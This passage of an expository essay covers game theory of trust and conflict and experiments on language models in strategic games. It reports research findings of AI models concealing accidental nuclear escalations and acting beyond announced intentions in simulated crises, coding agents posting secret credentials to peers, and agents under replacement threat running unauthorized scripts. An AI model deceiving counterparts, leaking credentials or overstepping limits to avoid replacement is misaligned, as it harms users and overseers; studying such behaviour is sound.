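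A further objection is that a disposition can benefit an agent overall and still require it to act against its own interest. Once his neighbour has helped with his harvest, a selfish farmer gains by staying at home instead of returning the help, whatever he had intended. Danielson avoids this problem by asking which program a designer should build, because a program that can't revise its own rule can't abandon it later. But its partners also need to know that its operator can't revise the rule.

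Players can also cooperate without any lasting disposition to do so if their intentions are visible. *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2014) assumes that each player believes others may notice if it switches to defection, perhaps because it looks guilty. With the earlier payoffs, suppose a player expects its partner to cooperate, but thinks there is a probability *a* that the partner would notice a planned defection and defect too. Defecting then yields 5 − 4*a* on average, which is less than the 3 from cooperating if *a* is above one half. The player cooperates purely out of self-interest, and would stop if it became confident that it could hide its intention. Capraro and Halpern show that this assumption reproduces many patterns in how people play the prisoner's dilemma and several other games.

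### How people treat cooperative machines

Experiments with machines show how people treat a partner they expect to cooperate but have little reason to feel guilty about exploiting. In *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021), 403 people played a trust game with either a person or an AI agent that imitated human choices. The first player could end the game, giving each player 30 points, or trust the second player. The second could then share the gains, for 70 points each, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing.

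Among the second players, 79% expected a human partner to trust them and 83% expected an AI partner to, which was not a significant difference. But when their partner did trust them, 75% shared the gains with a human and only 34% did so with an AI.

The trust threshold in this game is 30/70, or 43%. A player who declined to trust got 30 points. People who trusted another person got about 53 points on average, while AI agents that trusted a person got only about 24. An AI agent that learned from records of people dealing with one another would therefore trust people far too readily.

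The other games suggest that selfishness was the main reason. In a prisoner's dilemma, 29% of those who expected a human partner to cooperate defected anyway, compared with 46% of those who expected an AI to cooperate. But in a stag hunt, where defecting against a cooperator leaves both players with fewer points, cooperation was not significantly lower with AI agents (80%) than with humans (86%). If people had simply wanted to beat machines, they would have cooperated less with them there too. Karpus and colleagues also found that people felt guilty about exploiting humans but not about exploiting AI agents. Each game lasted only one round, so fear of retaliation doesn't explain why people cooperated more with humans.

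In LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, Ophelia Deroy, the study's senior author, warns that people will exploit a robot if they realise it will cooperate no matter what. If nobody lets self-driving cars join the traffic, she says, the cars will cause jams at the side of the road.

*AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2025) reports a later experiment that found a smaller effect. In it, 402 people played a prisoner's dilemma with partners labelled by gender and as human or AI. Participants cooperated with humans in 50.7% of cases and with AI agents in 47.8%, not a significant difference. But they expected the partner to cooperate in 41% of their defections against AI agents, compared with 30% of those against humans. They therefore knowingly exploited AI partners in about 21% of all cases and human partners in about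 15%.

A reputation for cooperating can also be an advantage, as it was for partners labelled female. Bazazi and colleagues' figures, with human and AI partners combined, imply that participants expected cooperation from 73% of partners labelled female and 40% of those labelled male. When participants expected cooperation, they defected about 28% of the time, whichever label the partner had. Partners labelled female were therefore exploited more often overall (20% of cases, against 11%), but participants also cooperated with them much more often (59%, against 40%). Their reputation attracted some exploiters, but it reassured many more people who would otherwise have defected out of distrust.

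## How does misjudging another agent lead to conflict?

An agent that wrongly trusts an exploiter loses what it put at risk. Wrongly suspecting a well-meaning partner can do more damage, because defending against the partner or punishing it gives it a reason to do the same. Conflict can also break out when one side misjudges how hard the other is willing to fight.

### One accident, many punishments

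Suppose Alice and Bob both play tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They cooperate until Alice defects by accident in round 3.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects by accident | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| Bob | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
| Alice's points | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
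| Bob's points | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Bob punishes the accident in round 4, when Alice has already gone back to cooperating. She punishes him for that in round 5, and they keep taking turns punishing each other. Each now averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3.

The alternation lasts until another accident. If a player cooperates by mistake when it meant to defect, both go back to cooperating. If a player defects by mistake when it meant to cooperate, both defect and get 1 point a round until the next accident. If accidents continue at a steady rate, the pair eventually spends a quarter of its time in each of the four possible combinations of moves. Each player then averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points, the same as if both chose their moves by tossing coins. Rarer accidents only delay the decline. If one move in a hundred goes wrong, the expected payoff is 2.58 points in round 50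 and 2.38 in round 100.

Harsher players suffer more. If both respond to any defection by defecting for good, a single accident leaves them with about 1 point a round for the rest of the game, because later accidents can't restore cooperation. When the size of the punishment can vary, the conflict can also escalate. If each side returns 20% more harm than it received, the tenth reply is about six times as harmful as the original wrong.

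An observation error can start the same sequence. If Bob mistakenly records that Alice defected, he defects in the next round, believing he is retaliating. Alice sees his defection as unprovoked, so each now has a record of the other defecting first.

A tit-for-tat player retaliates against any defection, whatever the reason for it. If Alice recognised Bob's defection in round 4 as fair punishment, she could let it pass, which would end the quarrel at once.

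### Firmness that calms and firmness that provokes

Suspicion can also grow out of purely defensive steps, without any apparent wrong to retaliate against. A state that buys weapons to protect itself may make its neighbours less safe, which political scientists call the security dilemma. According to the British International Studies Association, some scholars think states cannot escape it, while others think even enemies can build trust.

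The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), contrasted two models of how such rivalries work.

| | Deterrence model | Spiral model |
|---|---|---|
| What the other side wants | To expand, if it can do so safely | To be safe |
| What it concludes from firmness | An attack would fail | We are hostile |
| What it concludes from concessions | We are weak | We may be peaceful |
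| Usual historical example | Britain and France giving way to Hitler in the 1930s | The approach to war in 1914 |

The two models imply opposite policies, and each is right about some opponents, so a state has to judge which kind it faces. Suppose that a state that stays armed loses 1 point if its neighbour is expansionist and 5 points if its neighbour is peaceful, because it frightens a peaceful neighbour into war. A state that conciliates loses 5 points if its neighbour is expansionist and nothing if its neighbour is peaceful. Staying armed is then the better policy only if the probability that the neighbour is expansionist is above 5/9, or about 56%.

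A neighbour's response to firmness may not show whether it is frightened or expansionist, because either kind of state may buy more weapons. Suppose a state thinks its neighbour is 20% likely to be expansionist, and that either kind of neighbour would be 90% likely to arm in response to the state's own weapons. If the neighbour does arm, the state should still think it is 20% likely to be expansionist.

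But Jervis argued that states tend to assume their own peaceful aims are obvious to others. A state that makes this mistake will think that a peaceful neighbour has nothing to fear and would arm only, say, one time in ten. When the neighbour does arm, the state raises its estimate of the probability that the neighbour is hostile from 20% to 69% after one round and to 95% after two. The neighbour may be making the same mistake about the first state. Bob made this mistake when he assumed that Alice knew he was helpful and concluded that she punished him out of selfishness.

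### When peaceful states are right to be wary

Andrew Kydd showed in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) that states can end up in conflict without any such bias. In his models, each state is uncertain whether the other would return cooperation or exploit it, and revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

The stag hunt shows how mistrust can stop peaceful states from cooperating. With the payoffs used earlier, a peaceful player should cooperate only if its partner is more than 75% likely to do so. If 30% of states are expansionist and nobody can tell which, a peaceful state can expect cooperation at most 70% of the time, so it shouldn't cooperate. As a result, 49% of all pairs consist of two peaceful states that fail to cooperate. A state may also refuse to cooperate because it doubts that its neighbour trusts it. If it is 90% sure that its neighbour is peaceful, but thinks that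 even a peaceful neighbour has a 20% chance of mistrusting it too much to cooperate, it expects cooperation with a probability of only 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, which is still below the threshold.

Kydd nevertheless argued that an outside observer who sees two states in conflict should become more suspicious of both. Suppose that both states are peaceful in 80% of pairs, and that 10% of these pairs end up in conflict anyway, compared with 60% of the other pairs. When a conflict occurs, the probability that both states are peaceful falls from 80% to 40%, so tragic misunderstandings are common but explain fewer than half of the conflicts. Kydd applied this reasoning to the start of the Cold War and concluded that much of the mistrust was justified, because the Soviet Union was not trustworthy.

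Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, raises a different difficulty for spiral theories, which need to explain why two states that don't want a war can't avoid it by talking. He finds it far-fetched that two states in a stag hunt would fail to reach the better outcome if coordination were their only problem. He argues that they also disagree about who should get what, which gives each a reason to mislead the other.

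### Misjudged resolve

Fearon starts from the fact that war is wasteful. Whatever the outcome, both sides would have been better off agreeing to it beforehand and saving the cost of fighting. Suppose that two sides dispute a prize worth 1, that each would win a war with a probability of one half, and that fighting costs each of them 0.1. War is then worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to each, so both prefer any division that gives each side more than 0.4. In general, if *p* is the first side's chance of winning and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the two costs, both prefer peace whenever the first side's share is between

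*p* − *c*₁ and *p* + *c*₂

These costs depend on both the damage a side expects and how much it values the prize, so a side that cares little about the prize has a high cost of war even if it expects few losses.

Now suppose that one side, the proposer, demands a share and the other, the responder, either accepts the rest or fights. The proposer doesn't know whether the responder is tough, with a war cost of 0.1, or soft, with a war cost of 0.4. War is worth 0.4 to a tough responder and only 0.1 to a soft one. A demand for 0.6 is safe, because it leaves 0.4 and either type accepts. A demand for 0.9 leaves 0.1, which a soft responder accepts and a tough one refuses. (A responder that is indifferent is assumed to accept.) If the probability of "tough" is *t*, the larger demand yields on average

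0.9 × (1 − *t*) + 0.4*t* = 0.9 − 0.5*t*

This is more than 0.6 whenever *t* is below 0.6.

| Probability that the responder is tough | Average from demanding 0.6 | Average from demanding 0.9 | Better demand | Resulting chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.9 | 20% |
| 40% | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.9 | 40% |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0% |

A proposer that mistakes a tough responder for a soft one demands too much, and the responder goes to war, although both sides would have preferred an even split. For example, if the proposer thinks there is a 20% chance that the responder is tough when the chance is really 80%, it demands 0.9, gets an average payoff of 0.5 instead of 0.6, and has an 80% chance of war.

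The proposer can reason well and still end up at war. If 40% of responders are tough and the proposer knows this, the larger demand is still the better gamble, even though it leads to war 40% of the time. Better judgement would prevent these wars only if it let the proposer tell which responders are tough.

The opposite mistake, taking a soft responder for a tough one, avoids conflict but gives the responder 0.4 instead of 0.1, at the proposer's expense. An extortionist can profit in the same way from an undeserved reputation for revenge. If it threatens to do 1 point of damage unless it receives 0.2, the victim gains by paying whenever it thinks the extortionist is more than 20% likely to carry out the threat. The victim may keep paying an extortionist that would never have acted, because paying prevents the victim from finding out.

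Both sides can also misjudge their chances of winning. If each believes it has an 80% chance of winning a prize worth 1 but would lose 0.1 in the fighting, each expects 0.7 from war, and no division of the prize can give both that much. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty.

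### Why asking doesn't settle it

The proposer could simply ask the responder whether it is tough. A soft responder gains 0.3 by being believed when it says yes, so both types would say yes and the answer would be worthless. Fearon proves that if announcements are free, the proposer makes the same demand whatever the responder says, and the risk of war stays the same. (The proof excludes cases where the proposer chooses its demand at random.)

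Agents may also want to seem weaker or more peaceful than they are. Japan had good intelligence about Russian forces and an effective plan of attack. Revealing the plan might have convinced the Russians to compromise, but would also have helped them defeat the attack.

In July 1914, German leaders had to judge whether Russia would fight if Austria attacked Serbia. On 21 July, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures. The warning had little effect because German leaders expected Russia to bluff. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor also concealed how strongly Germany supported Austria and avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, because he didn't want Germany to look like the aggressor. Fearon suggests that the British foreign secretary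 may therefore have recognised too late that Germany needed a stronger warning.

A signal is more convincing if a soft responder would be reluctant to send it. For example, states mobilise troops, sign alliances, or make public promises that would embarrass them if they backed down. Such signals can themselves cause a war. Suppose the responder makes a public pledge that will reduce its payoff by 0.35 if it accepts less than 0.4. If offered 0.1, even a soft responder would now rather fight, for a payoff of 0.1, than accept and end up with −0.25. If the proposer sees the pledge in time, it demands only 0.6, and the responder gains 0.3. If the proposer misses the pledge or doubts it, it still offers 0.1, and they fight a war that the responder would otherwise have avoided.

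Concern for reputation can also lead an agent to fight over something of little value. If conceding would persuade others that the agent is soft, a war that leaves it worse off in this dispute may still benefit it by bringing better offers in later ones. Fearon notes that scholars sometimes explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam this way.

### Language models in simulated crises

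Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, all released in 2025 and since replaced by newer ones. In each turn, each side predicted the other's next action, announced its own intentions and then secretly chose what to do. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and Payne gave each a number that the models could not see, with 450 marking the first actual use of nuclear weapons and 1,000 all-out war.

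| Model | Average error of its predictions | How far opponents' actions exceeded predictions, on average | Predictions within 50 points | Predictions at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 51% | 8% |

Claude's predictions were the most accurate and showed almost no bias. GPT-5.2 predicted too little aggression and Gemini too much. Most predictions were reasonably good, but a few bad ones decided games.

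GPT-5.2 usually showed restraint when a game had no deadline. Its opponents learned to rely on this and escalated, and GPT-5.2 lost all four of these games against other models. In games with a deadline, it escalated much further and won six out of eight. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory in turn 11 and took an unfulfilled nuclear threat as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was cracking. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike, well beyond what Claude had predicted, and won. Claude had inferred that GPT-5.2 was generally reluctant to escalate from how it behaved while it could still hope to recover. The games with a deadline also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

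The simulation also included accidents. Any nuclear-level action, even an alert or posturing, had a 5% to 15% chance of turning into a more extreme one, and only the side responsible was told that it was unintended. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The models were prompted to consider disclosing them, but none told its opponent that an escalation had been a mistake. Some treated the confusion as an advantage, since an opponent might now think them more reckless than they were.

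Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. Payne compares this to the human tendency to explain other people's actions by their character and overlook their circumstances. But opponents were usually right to assume this about Claude. It went beyond its announced intentions in 70% of its actions in the middle of the scale and 60% of those near the top, far more often than accidents could explain. When an agent often deceives its opponents, they find it harder to recognise its real accidents.

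Opponents made a less aggressive move after only 27% of the 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". One can't tell whether the threats helped without knowing how often opponents would have backed off anyway. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The rules encouraged this by giving territory to the side that escalated further in a turn. Each side's briefing also described the other in hostile terms, so the models didn't start with a neutral view of their opponents.

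*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a much simpler game. In each period, two agents chose between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ended as soon as either attacked. As in the prisoner's dilemma, an agent would do best by attacking a peaceful opponent and worst by staying peaceful and being attacked. The players were GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, both from 2025, and versions of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. Each variant of the game ran 80 times.

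| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% |
| The same, with public messages | 42.5% |
| Three agents, unknown length | 81.3% |
| Two agents, known to last ten periods | 100% |

Of the 52 wars in the basic version, 51 began in the first period, before either agent had any evidence about the other or a spiral had time to develop. Prior beliefs and the payoffs must therefore have decided these games. In 25 of the 52 wars, only one side attacked. If that side attacked out of fear, it misjudged its opponent, but it could equally have been trying to exploit the other agent.

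When agents could send messages, the number of wars in the first period fell from 51 to 33, even though agents could not read the messages until the following period. The prospect of communicating must have changed their choices. Models also differed greatly. Sonnet never attacked in the basic version or the one with messages, while GPT-5 ended up in war in 96% of its games across all versions.

A model's conduct in a single crisis is weak evidence of a lasting tendency. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios on nuclear policy, varied which country was deciding, and asked every question five times. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025 and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro. In scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for Baidu's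 ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM. On average, a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of these questions. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

An opponent that has tested a model in one language could badly misjudge its resolve in another. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the same fictional crisis and the same history of earlier moves, changing only the language of the prompt. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

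### What AI may change

Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, expects advanced AI to change how well agents can commit to a course of action, how easily they can modify themselves or create successors, and how well they can model one another, all of which matter in these conflicts. He also warns that losses from failed bargaining may grow as agents become more powerful.

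Better models of other agents could prevent some wars over misjudged resolve. If the proposer in the earlier example could verify that the responder was tough, it would demand 0.6 and they would not fight. Clifton also suggests that two sides disputing something that can't be divided could use a simulation they both trust to find each side's chance of winning a war, then award the prize by a lottery with those odds. With even chances and a war cost of 0.1, the lottery is worth 0.5 to each side, while a real war is worth 0.4. But the loser of the lottery has nothing and could still expect 0.4 from fighting, so the plan works only if both sides can commit to accepting the result. They would also have to give the simulation honest information about their strength.

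Being better able to make commitments can also be dangerous. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, so both have a reason to do it first. If both do it at once, they crash. Clifton worries that AI systems, or the people in charge of them, may enter such "commitment races" by binding themselves early to carry out threats.

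His payoffs show how a misjudgement could cause a crash. A driver gets 1 for going straight while the other swerves, −1 for swerving while the other goes straight, 0 if both swerve and −10 in a crash. Suppose the other driver has already thrown out the wheel with probability *s*, and will otherwise swerve. Committing to go straight then gives 1 − 11*s* on average and swerving gives −*s*, so committing is better only if *s* is below 10%. A driver who estimates this chance at 5% when it is really 20% will commit and lose 1.2 points on average, whereas swerving would lose 0.2.

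When agents are more transparent to one another, one may discover a rival's dangerous commitment in time to avoid making its own. But transparency also gives agents more reason to make threatening commitments, which are more useful when others can see them.

### Conflict without misjudgement

Agents can also fight when they understand each other perfectly. Fearon describes two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a shoot-out, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise of peace. Repeated dealings don't help, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate.

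The same problem arises between states if striking first brings a large enough advantage. Suppose that whichever side attacks first wins 70% of the time and that war again costs each side 0.1. Each can then expect 0.6 from a surprise attack, and no division of a prize worth 1 gives both sides that much. If the attacker's chance is only 55%, each expects 0.45, so any division that gives both sides more than 0.45 is stable. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been large enough to rule out every agreement. Even in July 1914, when European leaders had extreme views about the value of attacking first, he finds no sign that they thought this advantage ruled out every agreement.

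He considers wars to prevent a rival's rise more common. Suppose that a prize worth 1 is at stake in each of two years, and that the winner of a war keeps it from then on. The rising side has a 20% chance of winning a war this year and a 90% chance next year. Each side loses 0.1 by fighting. If the declining side fights now, it expects 2 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.5. If it keeps the peace, it gets at most 1 this year and nothing next year, when its prospects in a war will be so poor that the rising side can demand everything, so it attacks now.

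Both sides would prefer a division in which the declining side gets 0.8 each year, for a total of 1.6, and the rising side gets 0.4 in total instead of the 0.3 it expects from war. But both know that the rising side will have no reason to keep to this division in the second year. In this example, the declining side would be wrong to trust its rival. The terms it would have to accept once its rival was stronger give it a reason to fight, even if it doesn't fear an attack.

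The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this to the possibility that one state will develop AI far more capable than people. It argues that private information and the inability to make binding promises contribute to a significant risk that rivals would attack first, and it considers the lack of binding promises more important. If so, rivals who judged the leading state's intentions correctly might still not be reassured without some guarantee of what it would do with its new power.

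Misjudgement and commitment problems can also make each other worse. In the earlier example, when neither side gains from striking first, any division that gives each side between 0.4 and 0.6 of the prize is stable. If the side that strikes first has a 55% chance of winning, this range is half as wide. A proposer that slightly misjudges what the other side will accept is then more likely to make a demand that leads to war.

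## How well do present AI agents judge one another?

An agent that judges others well should treat an exploiter differently from a reciprocator. In most experiments with language models, researchers therefore vary the partner and observe whether the model's behavior changes. They seldom record what the model believes about its partner, so a model that judges its partner correctly but responds badly can look like one that misjudged it. In Payne's crisis simulations, models did have to predict their rivals' moves, but only three models took part.

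### Extortionists and generous partners

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0). Two were instruction-tuned models, trained to follow requests and answer directly, and three were reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of four programmed opponents.

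Two of the opponents were extortionists, which never cooperate after their partner has defected. After their partner has cooperated, they cooperate just often enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the partner, but keep the larger share of the gain. The other two were generous programs, which cooperate in the first round, always repay cooperation and sometimes forgive a defection. The probabilities that Jung and colleagues gave these programs imply the following long-run averages per round.

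| Opponent | If the model always cooperates | If the model always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Strong extortionist | Model 1.9, opponent 3.7 | 1 each |
| Mild extortionist | Model 2.5, opponent 3.3 | 1 each |
| Mildly generous | 3 each | Model 1.6, opponent 0.9 |
| Strongly generous | 3 each | Model 2.2, opponent 0.7 |

Jung and colleagues measured how much more often a model cooperated with the generous opponents than with the extortionists. They also measured how far its cooperation rate fell after a betrayal, meaning a round in which it cooperated and the opponent defected, compared with its rate after both players cooperated. Those two rates are among the four numbers that strategy classifiers use to describe a player. The drop would be 100 percentage points for tit-for-tat and zero for an unconditional cooperator.

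| Model | Kind | Extra cooperation with generous opponents (points) | Drop after betrayal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 53 | 93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 33 | 47 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Reasoning | 2 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Instruction-tuned | 7 | 14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | −12 | −28 |

Jung and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned models comply passively with exploiters, while reasoning models pursue short-term gains and so lose the benefits of lasting cooperation. The division is less clear than this suggests. Olmo, a reasoning model, distinguished between opponents even less than Gemma did, and two or three models of each kind are too few to generalize from.

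A high score on these measures also doesn't mean that a model did well. Steady cooperation earns the most against all four opponents in the long run, and a model that stops cooperating with the strong extortionist gets 1 point a round instead of 1.9. Refusing would make sense against an exploiter that could respond by offering better terms, as a person might, but these programs could not learn. Llama therefore lost less by continuing to cooperate with extortionists than the word "exploited" implies. But its choices were not shrewd, because no sensible view of its partners would explain why it cooperated less with the generous opponents, and more after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation.

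Qwen's written reasoning shows a more specific mistake. It treated its opponent's chance of cooperating as fixed and overlooked that the opponent's next move would depend on Qwen's own. In one game it let *p* stand for the probability that its opponent would cooperate, calculated that cooperating would yield 3*p* and defecting 4*p* + 1, and defected because the second number is always larger. Later it estimated *p* from the record at about one half and defected again. The arithmetic is correct for a single round, but it leaves out how defecting affects later rounds.

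Jung and colleagues then added one sentence to the instructions for only two models, Qwen and Llama, a reminder that the best move in a single round may not lead to the highest total. Qwen's extra cooperation with generous opponents rose from 53 to 80 points, so Qwen must already have been able to reason about later rounds. Llama's hardly changed.

### Scores and good company

Even the models that hardly reacted to betrayal used a reputation score. In a second test, Jung and colleagues had the models play single rounds with strangers, each of whom had a public score between −5 and 5 and a short record of cooperation and defection. Reasoning models cooperated 53 points more often with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones, and instruction-tuned models 37 points more often. Perhaps a score printed in the instructions is easier to use than a history the model has to interpret. But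 this was a form of image scoring, so the models couldn't have known if a stranger had defected only against cheats.

Reasoning models also cooperated 12 points more often when they believed that future opponents would see their choice. When the choice was private, they sometimes defected more against strangers with a perfect 5 than against those with a 4. The deviation was small, but it is what one would expect from an agent that judges trustworthiness correctly and exploits it.

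In a third test, five copies of one model each played ten rounds with every other copy, without knowing which copy was which. In some groups, two of the copies had instructions to keep cooperating and to treat an occasional defection as a mistake. Their presence raised the cooperation rate of the other three by about 9 points among reasoning models but lowered it by about 10 points among instruction-tuned models.

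### Larger models, in four games

The models in *SODE* had between 7 and 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial ones. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning) as well as two weaker ones, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. Newer models have since replaced most of these too. Each model had instructions to maximise its own points, so the results show how well models pursue a selfish aim, not how considerate they are without such instructions.

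The models played a prisoner's dilemma, a trust game, a game in which three players pay into a common pool, and the traveller's dilemma. In the last, two players each name a price between $2 and $5. Both get the lower price, but the player who named it gets $2 more and the other gets $2 less, so each wants to undercut the other slightly. Every combination of models played each game three times, and each model made 8,586 decisions in all.

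Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules in ways that can reward cooperation. In one version, the same players met repeatedly. In two others, players changed partners every round. In one of these, they saw the new partner's last few rounds, and in the other they also saw the records of that partner's earlier partners. In the remaining versions, players could hand their decision to a mediator with a published plan, or sign a contract that transferred points depending on what each player did. The table shows how far each version moved the players from universal defection (0%) towards full cooperation (100%). The last column shows the results after simulated users had gradually switched to whichever models earned most.

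| Rules | All six models equally common | After users switched |
|---|---|---|
| Single round, no additions | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| New partners, with their records | 32% | – |
| New partners, with their records and their partners' | 23% | – |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

In single rounds, nearly all the models defected nearly all the time. The exception was GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time in three of the games. In some cases it identified the move that was better whatever the others did, but still chose at random in order to "stay unpredictable". Its cooperation came from poor strategy, so anyone who took it for kindness would have misjudged the model. GPT-4o also had the worst results overall.

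Cooperating in a repeated game requires some trust in the partner, but not much. In *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. After every round the game had an 80% chance of continuing, so it lasted five rounds on average. Suppose the partner either cooperates until someone defects and then defects for good, or defects from the start. A player who cooperates until the partner defects will then score more on average than one who always defects, provided the chance that the partner is the first type is above 25%.

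| The agent's plan | Against the first kind of partner | Against the second |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate first, then copy the partner | 10 | 4 |
| Always defect | 7 | 5 |

Cooperating in the first round is better if the partner is more than 25% likely to be the first kind. But GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round of the common-pool game and the traveller's dilemma, even when they would meet the same players again.

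Reputation supported cooperation much less than repeated play did. An agent that meets a new partner every round has to believe that later partners will check its record and reward it for having cooperated. The models seem to have doubted this. In these versions of the games, 58% of their written justifications mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies. They defected against 80% to 100% of the partners that had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. This may be partly because partners without a record appeared only in the first round, before any agent had been betrayed.

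Cooperation was lower with the additional records (23%) than without them (32%), though the difference may be due to chance, since the margins of error were about 10 and 14 points. An observer needs these records to tell fair punishment from exploitation, but the results give no sign that the models used them to excuse justified defections.

Contracts and mediators did better partly because they leave players less to judge about each other. A player that is guaranteed a payment if its partner defects does not need to know whether the partner is honest.

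### Partners that are copies

A language model may interact with a copy of itself, and its developer or user may tell it so. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) tested whether telling models this changes how much they cooperate. Four models played repeated rounds of a game in which players pay into a common pool. They were told either only that the other players were AI agents or that they were playing against themselves. How much they cooperated differed significantly depending on what they were told, although the game and its payoffs stayed the same.

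An agent could have a good reason to respond to such a label. Suppose it expects a copy to make the same choice with probability *m*. With the payoffs used earlier, it expects 3*m* points if it cooperates and 5 − 4*m* if it defects, so cooperation looks better when *m* is above 5/7, or 71%. Decision theorists dispute this reasoning, because the agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's choice. Two copies may also have different instructions, users and histories, all of which lower *m*.

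Models may treat a partner as a copy of themselves even when nobody has told them anything about it. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), agents based on Google's Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource or chose how much to produce for a common market. The agents didn't know how much the others valued the goods, and their written reasoning shows that they assumed the others' payoffs worked like their own.

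In one exchange, an agent judged its rival sensibly by considering what the rival knew when it acted. Both agents first bid 0.5 for half of a resource worth 2 points, so each made a profit of 0.5. In the next round, one cut its bid to 0.1 and the other to 0.2. The lower bidder got the smaller share, but it noted that its rival had reduced its bid before seeing the lower one, and took this as a sign of willingness to cooperate. It kept its bid at 0.1, which would give each agent a profit of 0.9 if the rival matched it.

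The agents were less forgiving when they saw a partner depart from cooperation. Yao and colleagues summarise their behaviour with a weight θ that an agent gives to the others' payoffs:

θ = (what it can observe) × (share of rounds remaining) × exp(−λ × size of the partner's last deviation)

where λ is a constant that sets how strongly the agent reacts. The first factor is 1 when the agent can see what each of the others does and close to zero when it sees only totals. The last factor makes θ collapse after a single deviation, so an agent of this kind has little protection against accidents. Assuming that partners are like oneself also fails when they aren't. If the results of the game contradicted that assumption, the agents became less confident in their estimates and gave the others' payoffs less weight. Yao and colleagues fitted the formula to the agents' reasoning and moves, so it describes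 these games and may not predict others.

### A secret in exchange for help

In an experiment that the AI Alignment Foundation published in November 2026, a coding agent that misjudged other agents could expose a secret credential, a key that gives access to a computer system. Agents whose work had stalled could look for help on a message board. They posted the credential in 2% of 43 runs when the board was an ordinary one, and in 15% of 181 runs when other AI agents on the board set conditions for helping. The rate ranged from 0% to 68% depending on the model.

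The first figure represents a single run and the second about 27. If the true rate were the same in both settings, a gap this large in this direction would occur only about 1.5% of the time, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The cause is less clear because the second setting differed from the first in at least two ways: AI peers were present, and help came with conditions. An agent might give way to social pressure from peers, or it might hand over a secret whenever one is demanded, even by an automated form. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would also need runs in which peers help without conditions and runs in which a form sets the same conditions.

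The mix of models also affects the average. If one model posted the credential in 68% of its runs and accounted for a fifth of all runs, the average would be about 14% even if no other model ever posted it. We can therefore compare the two settings fairly only if each model made up the same share of the runs in both.

The leak also doesn't prove that an agent trusted its peers. A stolen credential can do far more damage than finishing one task is worth, so an agent should share one only if it is almost certain that nobody will misuse it. An agent that posts a credential may have badly overestimated its peers' honesty, but it may also have failed to consider who would read the post, or cared too much about finishing the task. Some evidence supports the last explanation. In *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents that had been warned they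 would be replaced if they failed ran untrusted scripts twice as often, even though the warning contained no information about whether the scripts were safe.

### A hundred mathematicians

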